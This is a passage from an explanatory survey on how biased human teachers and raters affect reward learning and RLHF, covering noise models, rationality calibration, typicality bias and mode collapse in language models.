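*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tests RIME on simulated teachers whose mistakes depend on what they are comparing. Some confuse runs that look alike, some are misled when a robot uses much more force in one run than in the other, and some make mistakes where the reward model is least certain. The researchers compared them with teachers who made the same number of mistakes uniformly at random. When 10% of the answers were wrong, the learner's average score was lower with the non-uniform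 mistakes in 20 of 24 combinations of task and error type. Each average comes from only five runs with widely varying scores, so many of these differences could be due to chance. In most tests, RIME wasn't the best of the four methods compared, even though the other three don't try to filter out mistakes.

Systematic mistakes can also do less harm than random ones. In a walking task with 40% wrong answers, the average score was 360 when the teacher confused similar runs and 120 when its mistakes were uniform. Similar runs usually earn similar rewards, so confusing them has little effect on the fitted reward function. In a pole-balancing task, the teacher was a small language model that can interpret images. It got 46% of the comparisons wrong, mostly those between similar images, but the learner did far better than with the same share of uniform mistakes.

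A learner can also treat bias as noise but estimate how much noise there is. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) does this with a short calibration. The person teaches tasks whose rewards the researchers already know, and the researchers then choose the inverse temperature β that best explains the person's answers. In simulations, five answers for each of four known reward functions were enough for the learner to do about as well as if it had known the true β.

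Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. For example, suppose a learner knows that one of two corridors is a step longer but doesn't know which, and its teacher says "left" once. If the learner assumes a β of 20, it concludes that the left corridor is shorter with 81% probability. If it assumes 200, it becomes practically certain, so one careless answer can convince it that the longer corridor is shorter.

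Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β helped even when people had systematic biases. But β can't represent a preference for one side, so the estimate can depend heavily on the calibration task. For example, an advisor might have a true β of 20 and an offset of 0.05 in favour of left. At a fork where left is one step longer, it says "left" 39% of the time, and the calibration gives a β of about 6. If right is one step longer, it says "left" 92% of the time, and the estimate rises to about 34. This is another reason to estimate β and δ together.

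### Learning a model of the bias

If the learner knows how its teacher is biased, it can correct for the bias. Chan and colleagues found that it can sometimes learn more than it would from a rational teacher. Shah and colleagues tested whether a program can work out the bias from a person's behaviour, so that researchers don't have to guess it.

Without further assumptions, a learner cannot infer both a person's reward function and their way of planning from their behavior. Any reward function is consistent with any behavior, because the person's way of planning could be to ignore the reward and always take exactly those actions.

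Shah and colleagues therefore assume that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough to infer the reward, because someone who maximises a reward acts exactly like someone who minimises its negative. So they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the reward in some of the tasks.

The method uses a neural network that turns a map and its rewards into a plan. If the learner knows the rewards in some tasks, it first trains the network to reproduce the person's behaviour in those tasks. It then keeps the network fixed and adjusts its guess about the rewards in a new task until the network's plan matches what the person does there. If it doesn't know the rewards in any task, it fits the network and the rewards together, while keeping the network close to optimal planning.

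Learning how the person plans could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting loss was much larger than the gain. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what researchers already know about human biases. A more accurate network would reduce the loss, but it would still need the extra assumptions.

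An offset fits this recommendation well. The researcher assumes the form of the bias and estimates only δ and β at forks with known rewards, which takes far less data than training a network. The learner can then allow for the preference at a new fork if the teacher has the same preference there. The teacher may not, since the students in Montello and colleagues' walking study weren't consistent from one pair of places to the other.

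### How far a wrong model can mislead

No model of a person is exact, so it matters how much a small error in the model changes the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this.

A tiny error in the learner's model of a person can cause a large error in the reward it infers. For any task with continuous actions, such as steering, and any set of observed actions, Hong and colleagues can construct a person who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This person is very artificial, because their behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data.

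The encouraging result excludes such cases. It gives an upper limit for the expected squared error:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) D

Here θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward, and θ̃ for the learner's estimates of them. D measures how much the person's action probabilities differ from the model's, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving D halves the limit. The constant c describes how sharply those probabilities respond to changes in the reward. The main condition is roughly that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it doesn't become attractive again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

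Even a small error in the reward can change what a learner does. If a teacher has an offset of 0.1 and the learner treats them as unbiased, the learner will infer that the left corridor's reward is 1.137 instead of 1. If the left corridor then becomes one step longer, the learner values entering it at 0.746 and entering the right one at 0.729, so it takes the longer route. Hong and colleagues limit their result to errors in the reward because some environments turn small errors into large losses.

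They also tested the idea on data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The learner had to infer the landing pad's position from how the craft flew. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed skilled flying would misread where they were heading. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated the imitation as the real player. They then gave the learner a series of models of the player, from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred the pad's position.

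This is good evidence that better models help, but the imitation combines ten people into one, which hides how they differ. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a single reward function if the model is right.

### When behaviour cannot reveal the bias

The limit that Biechy and colleagues proved, that watching someone's choices may never show whether they are biased, holds for any fixed distortion of wins and losses. Suppose that someone keeps choosing between options and learning from the results, and that option k pays with probability μₖ. The person sees a win as a win with probability u, and mistakes a loss for a win with probability v, whatever they already believe. Each option therefore seems to pay with probability

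νₖ = u μₖ + v (1 − μₖ)

The theorem states that this person acts exactly like an unbiased person whose options really do pay with the probabilities νₖ. Both must start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way. The table applies two distortions to four options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of paying | 20% | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| How it seems if u = 0.75 and v = 0.15 | 27% | 45% | 51% | 36% |
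| How it seems if u = 0.3 and v = 0.8 | 70% | 55% | 50% | 62.5% |

The person still prefers option 3 under the milder distortion, but the stronger one reverses the order, so they prefer option 1, which is the worst. Someone who only watches their choices would then conclude that option 1 is the best.

We can prove the theorem by following both people through one round. They start with the same beliefs, so they have the same chance of choosing option k. If they choose it, both see a win with probability νₖ. They then update their beliefs in the same way, so the same argument applies to the next round. Any given sequence of choices is therefore as likely from one person as from the other. A test that uses only choices and flags the biased person 70% of the time will also flag the unbiased person 70% of the time.

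The theorem has two important limits for teaching. A distortion that treats all options alike can't create a preference between equal corridors, because options with the same μₖ also have the same νₖ. The theorem also assumes that the observer doesn't see the payoffs. In Biechy and colleagues' simulations, an observer who did see them could tell the two people apart. A learner in interactive reinforcement learning receives the environment's rewards, so it can test the options itself. If option 1 rarely yields a reward, the learner can conclude that the teacher is mistaken or values something the reward leaves out. A learner that gets only a person's choices or comparisons can't check them in this way.

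Even an observer who can't see the rewards can expose confirmation bias by making an option fail repeatedly. In one of Biechy and colleagues' simulations, a person expects an option to succeed 83% of the time, and it then fails 16 times in a row. An unbiased person's expectation falls to 23%. The expectation of a person with strong confirmation bias, who mistakes each failure for a success because they expect success, rises to 95%. The observer can then tell the two apart from their next choice about 95% of the time. If the observer can't force the person to keep choosing the option, and can only make it fail when they do, this takes 27 rounds.

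The test works because the bias depends on what the person believes. Suppose instead that someone has a fixed tendency to overlook a quarter of their wins but never mistakes a loss for a win (u = 0.75 and v = 0). They recognize forced failures as failures, just as an unbiased person does, so both abandon the option at the same rate and the test doesn't detect the bias. If the person also mistakes 15% of losses for wins, they will see two or three wins among the 16 failures, and their expectation will fall to about 34% instead of 23%. That difference could show in their choices, but nobody has yet proved which interventions reliably detect such a bias.

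Sixteen failures in a row would frustrate most people, and Biechy and colleagues say fabricated outcomes should be strictly prohibited. A learner could instead apply Savage's small-bonus test with real evidence. It would show the teacher a run down the right corridor on a day when the reward there is slightly higher, then ask again.

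## Finding the same bias in human ratings of language models

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of answers. Unlike a learner at the fork, a model trained this way has no environmental rewards to check its teachers against, so even their slight preference between equally good answers can change what it writes.

### From votes to a trained model

The French government runs a website where anyone can compare language models. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the better one. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026.

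Developers use votes like these to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than another should win 52.5% of the votes. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well, but penalise it for moving away from its starting probabilities, because the scores are unreliable for text unlike anything the raters saw. Training looks for the probabilities π that maximise

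Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sums run over all possible answers y to a question. r(y) is the answer's score, π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The second sum, called the KL divergence, is zero if the model hasn't changed.

At the best π, moving a tiny amount of probability from answer B to answer A can't improve the total. This means that r − λ log(π/π₀) must have the same value for both answers. Rearranging gives

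π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / λ)

Suppose A and B are equally good and equally likely at the start, but raters find A more familiar, which adds 0.1 to its score. If λ is 0.05, the exponential is e², or about 7.4, so a 50:50 split becomes 88:12, although the raters would choose A only 52.5% of the time.

An advisor with an offset of 0.1 and an inverse temperature of 20 also says "left" 88% of the time. The numbers match because the ratio formula is the softmax rule with an inverse temperature of 1/λ, except that it also multiplies by the starting ratio.

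The result depends heavily on λ. With λ = 0.5, the same gap of 0.1 makes the ratio of A to B only 55:45. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes λ = 0.001 as common, and at that value A becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as B.

If the scores are equal, the ratio stays at its starting value whatever λ is. A model that starts at 90:10 ends at 90:10 with unbiased raters, and at about 98.5:1.5 if familiarity adds 0.1 to the score and λ is 0.05. A lopsided split after training is therefore evidence of biased raters only if the split was more even before training.

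### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have encountered before and tend to believe text that is easy to process.

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Their measure of typicality was ℓ, the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under a base model, which has learned from large amounts of text but not yet from people's preferences. They then fitted

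P(A is rated more helpful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)]))

The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. When A was more typical than B by one standard deviation of these differences, raters found A more helpful about 59% of the time. Using all 28,283 pairs and allowing for differences in correctness gave slightly lower estimates of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

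In four other collections, raters preferred the more typical answer 54% to 62% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers couldn't match those answers on correctness, and in one collection the rater was a language model.

Equally correct answers can differ in quality. The more typical answer may be clearer or better organised, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that text quality falls at both ends of the likelihood range. Some of the measured preference may therefore be for better writing. The regression also leaves out length, which often influences raters.

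Zhang and colleagues argue that typicality bias narrows a model's range of answers, an effect known as mode collapse. If raters add α log π₀(y) to an answer's true value, training raises the starting probabilities of equally good answers to the power 1 + α/λ and rescales them. A power above 1 shifts probability towards the answers that were already more common.

However, this formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas the estimates of α are for the average log-probability per token. For answers of 200 tokens, the estimate of 0.57 corresponds to about 0.003 in the formula. With λ = 0.05, the power is then only 1.06, which turns a 60:40 split into 61:39. With λ = 0.001, the power is 3.85, and the split becomes 83:17. The bias they measured could therefore have a large effect or hardly any, depending on the penalty.

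### How reward models magnify a preference

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for other preferences in 2,500 pairs of answers from a popular training dataset for reward models. When only one answer in a pair used list-style formatting, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

Even the smaller preference could have a large effect. If jargon were the only difference between two answers, a 54.4% preference would give a score gap of ln(0.544/0.456), or 0.18. With λ = 0.05, a language model that started at 50:50 would end up giving the answer with jargon 97% of the time.

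Bharadwaj and colleagues then tested what the reward models had learned. They took 100 questions for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote the answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges. On average, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models did worse than chance, disagreeing with people more than half the time.

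The result for lists is less clear evidence that the reward models magnify the bias. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, compared with 65.5% in the training data. But people also mostly preferred the list in these test pairs, and the models' preferences differed from theirs on only about 15% of pairs.

As a remedy, the researchers added training pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. This halved the average difference between how often reward models and people chose such versions, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Their disagreement on individual pairs fell much less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. A reward model can therefore choose the version with more jargon about as often as people do, but in different pairs.

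### Recovering the lost variety

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no further training. The user asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and picks one at random. Even if a model almost always gives the same joke when asked for one, its most likely response to a request for several can still contain a variety of jokes.

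Human raters scored how different two jokes were on a four-point scale. The average was 1.83 when the model was asked for one joke at a time, 2.93 when it was asked for several, and 3.01 when it was also asked for their probabilities, so most of the improvement came from asking for several jokes. The probabilities mattered more for poems, which scored 1.90 for single requests, 2.07 for lists and 2.39 for lists with probabilities. Asking for lists with probabilities takes more computation, and less capable models sometimes write worse answers with it.

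*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested a version of this on stories by 20 language models, which repeatedly used names such as Elara and Elias. Banning the usual names made other names common instead. Having the model write the story with blanks for the names, then propose sets of names with probabilities, worked better and reduced the chance that two characters shared a name by 89% on average.

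These remedies work because the model can still produce the less common answers, whereas a Q-learner that has never been down the right corridor has no knowledge of it to recover.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much one model's poems varied in meaning at successive stages of its training. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after training on comparisons. Verbalized sampling kept the score at about 30%. With ordinary requests, most of the loss came before the training on comparisons, so a bias in the comparisons can't have caused that part of the loss.

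### Other explanations

GX-Chen and colleagues trace the loss of variety to the training objective. With a small λ, even a tiny difference in scores puts almost all the probability on one answer. When scores are equal, training never makes a rare answer more likely relative to a common one. Perfect training with unlimited data wouldn't change either result.

Their remedy first replaces the scores of all answers above a chosen threshold with the score of one common, good answer. If both answers in the 90:10 example pass the threshold, this removes any extra score that raters gave for familiarity. The method then gives rare answers a bonus. In the example, with λ = 0.05, adding 0.05 × ln 9, or 0.11, to the rarer answer's score makes the split even.

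*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual direction averages over the answers the trained model gives, so it barely penalises the model for leaving out a good answer. The opposite direction averages over the answers the model ought to give, and penalises it for missing any. GX-Chen and colleagues found that changing the direction of the penalty doesn't prevent narrowing. Their finding is consistent with the first paper, which proposes replacing the whole objective, not just the penalty.

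Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising expected reward makes common answers more common. In their analysis, the ratio between two answers changes at the rate

d/dt log(p_A / p_B) = p_A a_A − p_B a_B

where p is an answer's probability and a is the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's average. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 50% of the time, correct answer B 40% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.9 and a is 0.1 for both A and B. The rate is 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01, and A gains on B although both are correct.

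If the model gave only A and B, their rewards would equal the average, so the ratio between them could change only through random sampling, as in the batches that Lochab and colleagues studied. Sinha and colleagues write that a KL penalty doesn't change their equation, but the objective they analyse doesn't include one. With the penalty, the best solution keeps the starting ratio between equally rewarded answers, so any drift should reverse if training continues long enough.

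They propose dividing each answer's reward by how often it appears in the batch, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. Two correct answers would each get 50%. Scores of 1.1 and 1 would give 52:48, so the method could also weaken a rater's bias. But comparisons determine only the difference between scores, so the same votes would also fit scores of 0.2 and 0.1, which would give 67:33.

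Training on comparisons can also damage a model in ways unrelated to raters' tastes. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rank four responses about driving. It put the best one first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but repeated a meaningless fragment of text when asked to write. Training had shifted the model's internal representations of good and bad responses in the same direction, which hardly affects a comparison between them. With this training method, 14 of 17 models collapsed. Direct preference optimization, a more widely used method, caused the same kind of shift but no collapse.

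Models can also be too varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two of a model's answers to the same question match, and divided that rate by the rate for people. If people split 50:50 between two answers and the model splits 88:12, the ratio is 1.58. If people split 88:12 and the model splits 50:50, it is 0.63.

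Before further training, three of the four models the researchers tested had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on survey questions. On programming tasks, where the researchers measured how similar two solutions were, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Training on enough human answers brought the ratios close to 1, whether they started above or below it. In separate tests on artificial languages, training on limited data left some models with too little variety and others with too much.

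Narrow answers are therefore not inevitable, but these models learned from examples of what people write rather than from comparisons. More comparisons wouldn't remove a preference that the raters share. The ratio can also miss a bias, because it equals exactly 1 when people favour A by 88:12 and the model favours B by 88:12.

### Simulating a biased labeller

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, simulated a biased labeller by tilting the true reward. They described each answer by 20 numbers, x, and defined its true reward as w · x, meaning that each number is multiplied by a weight and the results are added up. The labeller instead calculates

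(w + μv) · x

and always chooses the answer with the higher result. The vector v has length 1 and sets the direction of the bias, and μ sets its strength.

Suppose each answer has only two numerical features, quality and familiarity, and the true reward counts only quality. A labeller biased towards familiarity with μ = 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward for each unit of familiarity. If A is one unit more familiar than B and equally good, the labeller always chooses A. It still chooses A if B is better by 0.05, but chooses B if B is better by 0.2. A highest-value advisor with an offset of 0.1 behaves the same way at the fork.

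The tilt applies to every new pair, in proportion to how much the answers differ in familiarity, whereas an offset applies only to the actions the researcher chooses. The tilt also makes the labeller less accurate, which an offset at a fork with equal corridors does not. If w has length 1, v is perpendicular to it, and the differences between answers are spread evenly in all directions, a labeller with μ = 0.5 gets about 15% of pairs wrong.

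Frankel and colleagues combined 5,000 of these biased labels with 50 trusted ones. Their method estimates during training how much to rely on each set. When μ was 0.4 or less, the method did almost as well as training on the biased labels alone and better than training on the trusted ones alone. With stronger bias, it relied more on the trusted labels.

In tests on real preference data, the trusted labels came from people. The method treats those labels as correct, so if the people prefer familiar answers, it trains that preference into the model.

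### Equal quality is a judgement

The comparison with the two corridors works well for the mathematics. However, we can calculate that the corridors are equally good, and we can't do that for two jokes or two explanations.

People don't agree closely enough to settle the question either. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.24 between individual raters of text, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reaching moderate agreement would take about three times as many ratings, and good agreement nine times as many. Equal correctness ratings in Zhang and colleagues' pairs can therefore hide real differences in correctness. If typical answers are also more often correct, errors in those ratings would make people seem more biased than they are. Using more raters would reduce these errors.

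Some raters may have no settled preference. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), when answers have both strengths and weaknesses, people form a judgement on the spot from whichever aspect stands out. Under time pressure, they may rely on superficial features. The paper recommends letting raters answer "unsure", which would separate some ties from real preferences.

Familiarity can also be part of what makes an answer good. Conventional wording is useful in instructions for taking medicine, although familiarity makes a joke worse. A rater who prefers familiar wording in medicine instructions is like the teacher who values a quiet corridor, and a model that learns this preference serves its users better.

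Savage's small-bonus test is also harder to apply here, because nobody can say exactly how much a correction improves an answer. Instead of raising a reward slightly, a researcher could correct a minor error in the less familiar answer and ask the raters again. If they switched to that answer, their preference for the familiar one was probably weak.
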